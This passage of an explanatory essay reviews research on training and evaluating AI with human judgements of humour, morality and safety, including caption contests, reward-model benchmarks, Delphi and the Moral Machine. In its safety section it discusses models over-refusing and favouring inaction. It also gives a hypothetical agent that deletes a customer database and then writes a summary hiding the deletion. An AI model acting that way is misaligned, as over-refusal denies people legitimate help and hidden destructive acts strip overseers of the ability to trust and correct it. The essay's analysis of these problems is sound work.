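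A programmer can turn such ideas into rules if the kind of joke is narrow enough. In the 1990s Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie wrote JAPE, a program that searched a dictionary for words that sound alike and fitted them into riddle templates. For example, it turned "serial killer" into a riddle about a murderer with fibre, whose answer is "a cereal killer". Children aged eight to eleven found JAPE's most comprehensible riddles about as funny as published ones. However, its rules only covered how to build a pun, not how to tell a good one from a feeble one.

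The theories have the same limitation. If every joke contains an incongruity that the audience can resolve, this condition can rule out text without one, but it can't rank two jokes. For example, The New Yorker receives more than 6,000 captions in a typical week for the same incongruous drawing, and most of the writers are presumably trying to resolve the incongruity. Adding more incongruity doesn't reliably make a joke funnier either, because a listener who can't resolve it is baffled, while one who resolves it too early is bored. A measure of funniness would have to specify the right amount of incongruity for each listener.

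In *Humor in Collective Discourse*, Radev, Stent and colleagues (2015) tested a dozen automatic ways of choosing the funniest caption. The best predictors were negative sentiment, a focus on people, and wording similar to that of other entries. Positive sentiment came next. Since positive and negative sentiment both helped, voters may simply have disliked bland captions. A caption can score well on all of these measures, as it can on a count of puns, and still not be funny.

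Theory can still help to train a model. Vural and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen family in three stages. They first trained the models on guides and discussions by caption writers, then trained them to imitate step-by-step analyses of how a caption resolves the incongruity in its cartoon. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the models for picking the right caption and for reasoning that fitted the drawing. The largest model's accuracy at telling top captions from ordinary entries rose from 55.6 to 76.1 per cent. But when both captions had done fairly well with voters, its accuracy was 50.9 per cent, which is about chance.

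The improvement on the easier task depended on both theory and reinforcement learning. In tests on the smallest model, the two theory-based stages alone raised accuracy from 55.1 to 56.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning alone raised it to 59.0 per cent, and all three stages together raised it to 64.4 per cent.

### Early tests on the caption contest

The New Yorker caption contest became the standard test of whether models understand humour because it provides thousands of captions for the same cartoon and a record of what people thought of them. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) used 14 years of contests to test whether models could match a caption to its cartoon, pick the better of two captions, and explain the joke. They later added results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

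Given written descriptions of the cartoons, GPT-4 matched captions to them 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people who saw the cartoons. In identifying captions that the crowd had rated highly, GPT-4 was right 73.3 per cent of the time and people 83.7 per cent. Crowd workers preferred a human explanation of the joke to GPT-4's in more than two-thirds of cases.

The results were different for captions that the magazine's editors had chosen as finalists. People identified these 64.6 per cent of the time, and a version of GPT-3 trained on the contest did so 69.8 per cent of the time. A model given the captions but no information about the cartoon reached 64.5 per cent. The finalists' wording evidently differs enough from that of other captions for a model to predict the editors' choices from it about as well as people do.

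The human scores came from only three people, two of whom had worked on the study. Hessel and colleagues point out that these scores are not an upper limit for a model. The answer key records other people's taste, and one person's sense of humour is an imperfect guide to it.

In 2024 Zhang, Jain and colleagues published *Humor in AI*, a much larger collection with about 250 million caption ratings. Given a top-ten caption and one ranked around 1,000th, GPT-4 and similar models at that time picked the higher-ranked one in only about 67 per cent of cases.

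### Training on the voters' taste

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated three possible reasons why models did so badly: they might misunderstand the drawing, miss the joke, or have different taste from the voters.

Misunderstanding the drawing or the joke accounted for only a small share of the wrong predictions. Nearly a quarter of the machine-written cartoon descriptions contained errors, and correcting them raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, from 70 to 73 per cent. When o1-preview, an early reasoning model, supplied explanations of both captions, accuracy rose to 76 per cent. A humour expert judged that more than 85 per cent of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke. So a model could usually explain why a caption was funny and still fail to predict which of two captions people would prefer.

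To address the remaining problem, taste, Zhou and colleagues first tried *persona prompts*, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person. They asked GPT-4o to answer as, among others, a literature student, a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up with the magazine, and Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest. GPT-4o scored 73.5 per cent both without a persona and as Mankoff. It scored highest as the lawyer, with 76.5 per cent, a difference of six pairs out of 200.

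They then trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests, using the crowd's ranking as the correct answer, and tested it on 100 other contests. In half of the training pairs, one caption came from the top ten and the other from places 1,000 to 1,009. In the other half, one came from places 30 to 39 and the other from places 300 to 309. These pairs are much harder to judge because both captions are reasonably good. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the crowd.

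| Judge | Top 10 or around 1,000th | Around 30th or 300th |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o trained on rankings | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| The same, with explanations of the jokes | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five human experts | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

Most of the improvement came from training on rankings. This is strong evidence that people's choices contain information about humour that a general-purpose model does not use when asked to pick the funnier caption. A few thousand comparisons were enough for a model to learn much of this information.

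In the study's results table, the best human expert, Mankoff, scored 85.3 per cent on the easier pairs and the trained model scored 82.4, although the table's caption says the model outperformed him. The difference is too small to establish that he is the better judge, since his score alone has a standard error of 2.9 points. The experts also took a slightly different test. They saw the cartoons and judged only 50 contests, and the study describes their easier pairs as the top caption against the 1,000th, a slightly wider gap in rank than the model faced.

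The low scores on the harder pairs may mean that the models and experts missed a real difference, or that there was little difference to find. The contests that Hessel and colleagues studied averaged about 6,100 captions and 445,000 ratings each, or roughly 73 ratings per caption. The voting system shows promising captions more often, so the leaders get more ratings than that, but chance could still affect the order among lower-ranked captions.

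Differences in taste also played a part. On the harder pairs, two experts agreed with each other 67.7 per cent of the time, but an expert agreed with the crowd only 61.6 per cent of the time. Experts could not agree with one another more often than with the crowd if most of them preferred the crowd's favourite in every pair. Most experts therefore probably preferred the caption the crowd had placed lower in some pairs, though with a sample of only 50 pairs the difference could be due to chance. Vural and colleagues saw a clearer difference in one professional caption writer, who picked the contest's finalists perfectly but agreed with the crowd on only 40 per cent of the harder pairs. This writer knew the contest well and may have remembered some of the finalists.

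The trained model therefore learned the average taste of people who vote in one magazine's contest. Voters mark each caption "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", and the ranking uses the average. A caption that half of them mark "funny" and half "unfunny" can rank level with one that everybody marks "somewhat funny". A developer who used the model as a reward for jokes in general would assume that other audiences share these voters' sense of humour.

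### Guessing one player's choice

*Cards Against Humanity* is a party game in which players complete a sentence with an often crude or absurd phrase from a card. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) used records from an online version in which one person sees a sentence and ten cards and picks the funniest card. They gave 4,947 of these rounds to each of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

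The five models chose the same card as the player between 13 and 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random picking. A much simpler method, which ignored the sentence and picked whichever card had won most often in other games, did better than all five, at 19.1 per cent. A statistical model that also used the text of the sentence and the cards reached only 19.8 per cent.

These low figures do not show how far the models fall short of people, because each round records one player's choice. If two players given the same ten cards would agree only a fifth of the time, 18 per cent is close to the best that anyone could do, but if they would agree half of the time, it is poor. Fettach and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how often players would agree. The popularity method shows that at least 19 per cent is possible, but it had the advantage of data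 from more than 84,000 rounds of other players' choices. Nobody had trained the language models on the game, and training on choices helped most in the caption contest.

Fettach and colleagues found that two models picked the same card between 21 and 45 per cent of the time, more often than any model agreed with a player. They call this their most striking finding and suggest that the models have converged on a sense of humour of their own, but agreement alone is weak evidence of that. If players' tastes varied so much that the favourite card in each round won only a fifth of their votes, a model that always picked the favourite would match players 20 per cent of the time, while two such models would always agree with each other.

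The models' choices are better evidence. Four of the five models picked cards about bodily functions in 31 to 40 per cent of rounds, compared with 21 per cent for players. All five picked fewer cards than players did about politics and society (6 to 8 per cent against 14) and about identity (3 to 5 per cent against 10). Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training steers models away from these subjects, but did not test this.

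Some of the shared preferences had nothing to do with humour. Every model favoured cards in certain positions in the list, such as the third for DeepSeek and the last for Grok. A model's position and topic preferences predicted between 17 and 36 per cent of its picks without any information about the sentence to be completed. When the cards appeared in a new order, the models repeated their choice only 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

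### Reward models with no mistakes to find

Neither study tested the reward models that developers use in RLHF. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by Ying, Li and colleagues, tested them on creative writing, including comic pieces. Its benchmark contains 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts. The researchers removed texts with bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or obvious failures to follow the prompt, and rejected pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained raters scored the remaining texts for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three raters agreed on which text was better.

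Conventional reward models, which output a single number, picked the better text 52.7 per cent of the time on average. The study contrasts this with the 95 per cent that reward models reach on a standard benchmark where errors and safety violations can reveal the worse answer. The study concludes that current methods mainly teach reward models to detect mistakes.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it has problems. The average covers four reward models, one of them built to judge mathematics. Another, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6 per cent on the English pairs, well above chance for a test of that size. The mathematics model and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model from a different developer, have the same English average and identical English scores in seven of eight genres. Unrelated models would almost never match this closely, so one row of the results table is probably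 a copy of the other. Leaving out both rows raises the overall average to 54.7 per cent, which is still low.

Length was also not fully controlled. The lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so the preferred texts included some unusually long pieces.

Generative reward models write out their reasoning before choosing. One of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, scored 81.8 per cent on the English pairs and 73.3 per cent on the Chinese. The abstract reports the English score as the result for generative models as a group, but the other two scored 56.8 and 62.5 per cent in English, no better than the best conventional model, and the average for all three across both languages is 64.6 per cent. The results therefore provide little support for the claim that reasoning makes the difference. Fourteen general language models judging the same pairs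 averaged only 53.9 per cent, and those designed to reason did no better than the rest.

On the benchmark's comic writing in English, the best reward model scored 72.9 per cent, its second-lowest score for any genre. The fourteen language models averaged 49 per cent. However, this genre consists largely of parody and slang from fan, gaming and rap culture, and the raters scored creative quality rather than how much they laughed. The results are therefore better evidence about writing for particular subcultures than about jokes in general.

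Together with the caption contest, these results suggest that the training data matters more than the type of model. GPT-4o became good at judging captions after training on caption votes, with no change to its design. A reward model trained on ordinary chatbot answers gets little training on what makes one competent comic piece funnier than another.

### From judging jokes to writing them

A system that accurately predicts which jokes people like could help a model write them. The model could generate many jokes and keep the one people are predicted to like best. *MWAHAHA*, a 2026 competition in the annual SemEval series on language technology, offered a chance to try this. Systems had to write a joke about a given headline or with given words, so that they could not repeat old jokes, and people decided the winners by choosing between pairs of jokes.

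*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes the system that came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. For each prompt, the system generated 50 jokes with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, then used a preference model to compare them. The preference model was trained on 2,543 human judgements of one-line jokes and relied on 17 features, such as a clear punchline, exaggeration and dark humour. For each pair of jokes, a language model assessed which one had more of each feature, and a simple formula combined these assessments using weights learned from people's choices.

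Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that selecting jokes is now harder than generating them. Their victory is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. They did not enter a version of their system that picked one of its 50 jokes at random, so the strength of the models that wrote the jokes could explain the result. The system's advantage was also modest. Its English rating was 1041, and if the average entry was rated 1000, as is usual for such ratings, its joke would beat an average competitor's about 56 per cent of the time.

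Their tests on other audiences show the limits of what a preference model learns about humour. They trained the same kind of model on Reddit votes, on paid raters' judgements, and on choices by visitors to their website, Humor Arena. They then tested each version on all three groups.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
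| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The version trained on Reddit was the best at predicting what its own audience found funny, but it was almost useless for the other two audiences. The other versions transferred better, so some of what they learned applies to more than one audience. Tikhonov and Ivanov found that a clear punchline and a subverted expectation mattered in every dataset, while other features seemed specific to one community.

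Their comparison with an untrained judge is harder to interpret. When they asked a language model which joke was better, its choice matched people's only 32 to 41 per cent of the time. They more likely counted ties or unusable answers as errors than found a model that chose wrongly that often. If the low scores were real, reversing the model's choices would match the paid raters 68 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the trained model.

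#### Good judges that write badly

A model that judges jokes well does not necessarily write them well. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ranks nine language models as joke writers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, compared the jokes after identifying features such as incongruity and timing. On 90 pairs of jokes that three people also judged, Llama agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Llama scored between 0.43 and 0.46 with each person, and pairs of people scored between 0.33 and 0.45. Yet Llama's own jokes ranked eighth out of nine, and a second judge from another developer also ranked them eighth.

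This is a small human check for a ranking based on more than 25,000 machine judgements, and Ajayi and Mitra chose their judges after rejecting unreliable ones. But the contrast makes sense, because a judge has to compare two existing jokes, whereas a writer has to find a good one among an enormous number of possible sentences, nearly all unfunny.

Training a joke-writing model directly on preferences does not always close this gap. *HumorGen* (2026), also by Ajayi and Mitra, compared two versions of a small model. One was trained only to imitate examples, and the other was also trained on preferences with DPO. On 50 headlines, with Llama again as the judge, the first won 449 of its 700 comparisons and the second won 445. No people judged these jokes, so the result shows only that DPO made no detectable difference to Llama's judgments.

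Human ratings of generated jokes are more encouraging, though they come from small groups. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), twelve people rated cartoon captions from a system based on the theory that a joke sets two conflicting ideas against each other. Its captions averaged 3.51 and 3.38 out of 5 on two sets of cartoons, compared with 3.11 and 2.47 for the best of six other methods. A score of 3 meant "moderately funny" and 4 meant "funny". Theory can evidently help a model find a joke, although it cannot measure how funny the joke is.

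Ratings of single jokes also don't show whether a system can keep producing new material, as a comedian must. In 2023 Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90 per cent of the answers were versions of the same 25 jokes. Newer systems can avoid this repetition by combining several models and discarding near-duplicates, as Tikhonov and Ivanov did.

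## Ethics: moral judgements as training data

If one person laughs at a joke and another finds it dull, both can be right about their own reactions. But if one thinks it is wrong to read a partner's messages and the other thinks it is fine, each believes the other is mistaken. Someone who makes a moral judgement claims to be correct. Some philosophers deny that any moral claim is true, though they still have to explain why people argue as if some are.

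People also expect a moral judgement to rest on reasons, though nobody has to justify laughing. Someone who condemns a colleague for stealing should withdraw the judgement on learning that nothing was stolen. People also use moral judgements to sort acts into the forbidden, the permitted and the required. Giving a kidney to a stranger is better than keeping it, but nobody has to give one, so ranking acts from better to worse doesn't show which ones are required.

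### Two hard choices for a rater

Suppose a user asks how to get an elderly aunt to change her will in his favour. One answer suggests turning her against the rest of the family, and the other suggests falsely telling her that her daughter plans to sell the house. Both answers are wrong, but a rater who has to choose will pick the one she finds less cruel. Comparisons record only relative preference, so her choice looks the same in the data as a choice between two decent answers. A third answer that helps the user talk to his aunt honestly would rank first, but the ranking still wouldn't show that the other two are unacceptable. To find that out, the developer has to ask separately whether each answer is acceptable.

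Suppose a man asks whether his father would have lived if he had called the ambulance an hour earlier. One answer says his father probably would have. The other says nothing could have saved him. The rater thinks the second answer is less honest but picks it anyway. She may have judged that kindness matters more than honesty here, because the man is grieving and can't change what happened, which is a moral judgement she could defend. Or she may just have found the first answer unpleasant to read, which would produce the same ranking.

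The same rater could also rank answers differently depending on whether she is asked which she prefers, which is more honest, or which the assistant should give. Only the last question calls for an overall moral judgement, and her judgement could still be mistaken.

### Can ethics be written as rules?

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argued that a good judge does not follow rules that could be written down. If he is right, a developer cannot replace raters with a list of such rules. McDowell began with the kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. Kindness can't simply mean sparing people's feelings, because sometimes what matters is that somebody has a right to something. To be kind in the right way, a person must also recognise when fairness matters more, and the same applies to every other virtue. McDowell concluded that virtue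 is a single, complicated ability to see what a situation requires.

He then claimed that nobody could turn this ability into a code. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically would in some cases seem wrong to the person who wrote it, even if she had not changed her mind.

McDowell used an example from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule, whether or not she can state it. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and thinks he is doing the same thing as before. All his earlier answers fitted the teacher's rule, so no finite series of correct answers can prove that a pupil has grasped it. We are still confident that most pupils will continue correctly. McDowell thought this confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as similar, and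 that if even arithmetic depends on such a sense, ethics can too.

A reward model, like a person learning moral concepts, learns from a finite number of verdicts and then has to judge new cases. McDowell noted that people learn these concepts from a few examples and some talk about them, and he attributed their success to a common human nature and way of life. A neural network has neither, although a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who have both. Good results on familiar cases can't guarantee that a reward model will judge unfamiliar ones as people would.

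#### When a funny remark is a bad idea

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, based his argument on how reasons change with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates his view with the example of a funny remark. Its humour may be a reason to make the remark, no reason at all, or a reason to keep quiet. The humour can count in the remark's favour if the audience is receptive, stop counting if the remark is offensive, and count for more if the mood is unduly sombre. Dancy calls this *holism* about reasons and thinks it applies to nearly everything, including justice and courage.

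Generalists, who believe that morality rests on principles, have two main replies. The older comes from W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed duties such as keeping promises and showing gratitude. Each duty always counts in an act's favour, but another duty can outweigh it. Ross did not think anyone could write principles without exceptions for what to do overall.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply that reasons can depend on context and still follow rules. The example of the funny remark fits on one line:

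$$\text{strength of the reason} = h\,a\,(1-o)\,(1+m)$$

Here *h* is how funny the remark is. The other letters are 1 or 0, depending on whether the audience is receptive (*a*), the remark is offensive (*o*) and the mood is too sombre (*m*). A program could calculate the result, even though humour counts for nothing in some cases and double in others. A further term could make humour count against a remark that would humiliate someone.

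The dispute is then about whether the list of such conditions ever ends. McKeever and Ridge argue that it must, because people could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations behaved in regular ways. Their critics reply that even wise people may not be that reliable, and may fail in entirely new circumstances. The formula shows that holism alone cannot rule out a code, but it doesn't settle whether the list ends.

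The answer affects both writing a moral formula and learning from cases. If McKeever and Ridge are right, somebody could in principle write a moral reward function, and a network that learns from cases has a pattern to find. If Ross is right, a developer could list the duties in a rubric, but a judge would still have to weigh them. Furlan (2024) examines what McDowell's argument means for Ross's duties, and for the similar lists that medical ethicists use, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. If Dancy is right, no formula will work, and cases help less than one might hope, because a feature that counted in favour of an act in a thousand training examples could count against an act in the next.

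A moral function could still exist. Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way, so a table of every possible act could list a verdict for each. Particularists and their opponents agree that such a table would not be a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A trained network also outputs verdicts without explaining them, so a reward model that predicted moral judgements well would not refute particularism.

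### Forty million decisions about car crashes

Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that went online in 2016, chose whether a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone should stay on course or swerve. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

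Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones, so if one of the two groups had to die, visitors spared the young about three times out of four. They also showed weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

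Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster included Latin America and France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster.

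These visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues argue that the results are still informative, because countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to the American ones. But even a perfectly representative sample would not settle which rules are morally right. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age. The votes show that this rule would be unpopular, but Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion.

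The website also gave visitors no option to treat people equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option in a study published in 2020, most people chose it for features such as gender and social status. A visitor who thought a car should never consider wealth still had to save either the executive or the homeless person, and her choice was counted as evidence of how much wealth should matter.

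#### From votes to a decision rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed using such votes to make decisions automatically. They used data from 1.3 million people. For each voter, they estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature of an outcome, using a version of Thurstone's model of choice. They then averaged the weights:

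$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \bar\beta \cdot x$$

Here βᵢ is voter *i*'s list of weights, *N* is the number of voters, and *x* lists the features of an outcome. With the weights already averaged, the car would not need to hold a vote during a crash. It would multiply each feature by its average weight, add up the results and choose the outcome with the highest score.

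The method is transparent and fast, but its fixed weights leave out the context-dependence that Dancy described. It also gives majorities more influence than their share of the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) finds that, in a population of two groups, the minority wins less than its proportionate share of disputes, even when everyone answers honestly.

Suppose, for example, that 30 per cent of people hold one set of weights and 70 per cent hold another of the same overall size. The more the two groups disagree, the smaller the share of disputes in which the averaged weights match the minority's judgement. That share is about 26 per cent if the groups disagree about half of all randomly generated cases, and about 13 per cent if they disagree about five-sixths.

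### Delphi and everyday morality

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a language model trained to judge everyday acts such as ignoring a phone call or mowing the lawn late at night. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements. Most derive from about 292,000 rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about everyday situations. The researchers used programs to rephrase these rules, turn them into questions and reverse some of them, so the collection contains far fewer than 1.7 million independent human judgements.

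Delphi handled changes of context well for its time. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On 259 situations written to test such changes, it was right 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the better of two GPT-3 versions. This is some evidence that a network can learn the effects of context that make moral rules hard to write.

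Delphi's headline accuracy was 92.8 per cent. In the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe this as how often Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgements. The results table in the 2021 version suggests a looser standard. The figure is the average of two scores, 91.2 and 94.3 per cent, for how often a majority of three crowdworkers found Delphi's answer plausible. A crowdworker could find "it's rude" plausible even if she would have answered differently herself.

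When Delphi sorted acts into good, bad and discretionary (up to the individual), it matched the label 80.4 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common label would have scored 40.6 per cent. Merging "good" with "discretionary" raised Delphi's score to 93.5 per cent, so about two-thirds of its errors came from confusing good acts with those that were merely allowed. There was no separate label for acts that are required.

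Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on only 0.1 per cent of the data, roughly a thousand examples, and 93.2 per cent after training on all of it. It had already learned from a large body of text and from common-sense questions. This earlier training may have supplied much of the background that McDowell thought a learner needs.

#### Genocide and Christmas presents

Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make. It struggled with queries such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi classed spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. After visitors to the public website drew out racist and sexist answers, the developers added a disclaimer within days.

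Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias with 8,094 statements, each saying that one of 213 groups has one of 38 human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall and 6.07 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people "should have" each right, disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, where poor people often lack rights in practice.

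Delphi also reflected the people who supplied its data, who were mainly educated, white Americans. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find this offensive. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality and found that, despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the moral principles of the groups its raters came from.

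#### Prediction or verdict?

Talat and colleagues, in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objected to the project itself. They pointed out that Delphi's judgements were often not moral ones. It called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. They also doubted that anyone could define a representative sample of moral situations, and considered it a category error to derive ethical judgements from a crowd's answers.

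Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes people's moral judgements and does not prescribe moral truth. They deliberately included social conventions, citing psychologists who find no coherent boundary between convention and morality. This is a reasonable answer about coffee but a weaker one about allergies, which are a matter of health. The descriptive defence also fits badly with Delphi's output, because visitors to the website read a verdict ("it's wrong") and not a prediction ("most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong").

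The researchers agree that a crowd can share a prejudice. They follow John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that philosophers could look for patterns in many people's judgements, and later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns. Their attempt at this, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules such as "do not kill" and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7 percentage points better than Delphi on morally extreme queries and 2.0 points worse on the Norm Bank. The lower Norm Bank score may come from ordinary mistakes, but the test uses raters' answers as the key, so any case where a rule corrected the raters would also count as a mistake.

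### Who should get the kidney?

Kidney allocation is a more realistic test than a runaway car because hospitals have too few kidneys and must choose between patients. Rachel Freedman and others had earlier fitted a Bradley–Terry model to people's choices between patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. An algorithm then used the model's scores to break ties between equally good sets of transplants. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) replaced the single set of scores with a range and drew from it during matching, so that different views would sometimes determine the outcome.

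Methods that use moral judgements as training data usually ask each person each question only once. Boerstler and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked the same people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

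Most answers were therefore stable, even in hard cases, but the changes are difficult to interpret. Someone who alternates between two patients may have a constructed preference, or may think that both have an equal claim. She may also have reconsidered the case and found a better reason, in which case her last answer deserves more weight than her first nine. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) recommends repeating questions to separate deeply held views from passing ones. This would filter out the effects of mood but keep firmly held prejudices.

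#### How people say they decide

Keswani and colleagues, in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewed 20 members of the public about how they would choose between patients. Participants weighed the same attributes differently and used different methods, including shortcuts that simplified the decision. Some changed their minds, and some lacked confidence in their answers because they wanted more information. The researchers doubt that simple models, such as a weighted sum, can represent this kind of decision-making.

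A small example supports their doubt. Suppose someone gives a kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, unless the difference is less than five years, in which case they favour the patient with more dependants.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

She chooses B over A and C over B, because each pair differs by only four years. But she chooses A over C, because eight years is too much to ignore. She applies a sensible rule consistently, yet her choices form a circle, which no weighted sum can reproduce.

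Twenty interviews can't show how common such rules are, and people's accounts of their own choices are often unreliable. A weighted sum might still predict most choices correctly. That would be enough for a forecast, which only has to be accurate. But a patient who is refused a kidney can reasonably ask why, and an explanation based on the model may not match anyone's actual reasons.

### Comparing models with people

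Language models now give moral advice without special training like Delphi's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) finds that several of them prioritise patients' attributes very differently from people. The models also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin, whereas people sometimes did. Choosing a coin flip can be a moral position here, because it gives patients with equal claims an equal chance. Further training on a few examples often made the models more consistent and better at expressing indecision.

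Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the Norm Bank 79.5 per cent of the time, and take this as a sign of limited moral sense. But GPT-4 received no examples of how the raters used their labels. On the two-category tests, the older GPT-3 improved from 60.2 to about 76 per cent with 30 examples. Part of the gap between GPT-4 and Delphi may therefore reflect unfamiliar labels rather than different moral judgements.

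In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. This shows that readers found the model's advice persuasive, perhaps because they recognised better reasoning or perhaps because they liked its tone.

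Agreement with a majority is some evidence that a moral judgement is right. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a case correctly, and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, that figure falls to about 2 per cent. A model that always matched the majority would score 100 per cent for agreement in both situations. Most people in many past societies accepted slavery, and a model trained on their judgements would have classed it as acceptable.

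Researchers can test some moral judgements without knowing the right answer. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave language models and representative samples of Americans the same dilemmas, sometimes reversing the question so that "yes" meant refraining from an act instead of doing it. Most of the models leaned towards "no" either way, so rewording the question reversed their advice. The people showed no such tendency. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

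## Safety: harm, refusal and what raters cannot see

Cheung and colleagues found that language models favour inaction, and the simplest form of inaction for a chatbot is refusing to answer. Refusing could do more harm than answering, even though it can look safe because it rarely hurts anyone directly. For example, someone who asks how much paracetamol is too much may be a worried parent who needs the answer. To train a model to recognise when refusing would do more harm, developers need a score for safety, but they use "safety" to mean at least three different things.

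### Three meanings of safety

People call an answer unsafe if it offends or upsets someone, for example with a slur. A rater can judge this fairly well by reading the answer, because her reaction is part of what developers want to know, as it is with a joke, though other people may react differently.

People also call an answer unsafe if it helps someone do harm, for example by explaining how to make a poison. Raters see only the text, but the danger also depends on whether the instructions work, who reads them and what that person could have found elsewhere. Raters can usually tell which of two answers looks more dangerous, but that answer may not be the one more likely to help someone do harm.

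Agents are AI systems that act on their own, for example by editing files or sending emails. For them, safety also means staying within their instructions and permissions. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database and then writes a polite summary that doesn't mention it. A rater who only compares that summary with another agent's can't know about the deletion.

Developers sometimes merge these meanings. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has a language model judge, with a single yes or no, whether an answer is harmful. The instructions mention offensive content, help with dangerous or illegal acts, and careless advice on sensitive matters. A "yes" doesn't record which of these problems the judge found.

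### Why early assistants refused too much

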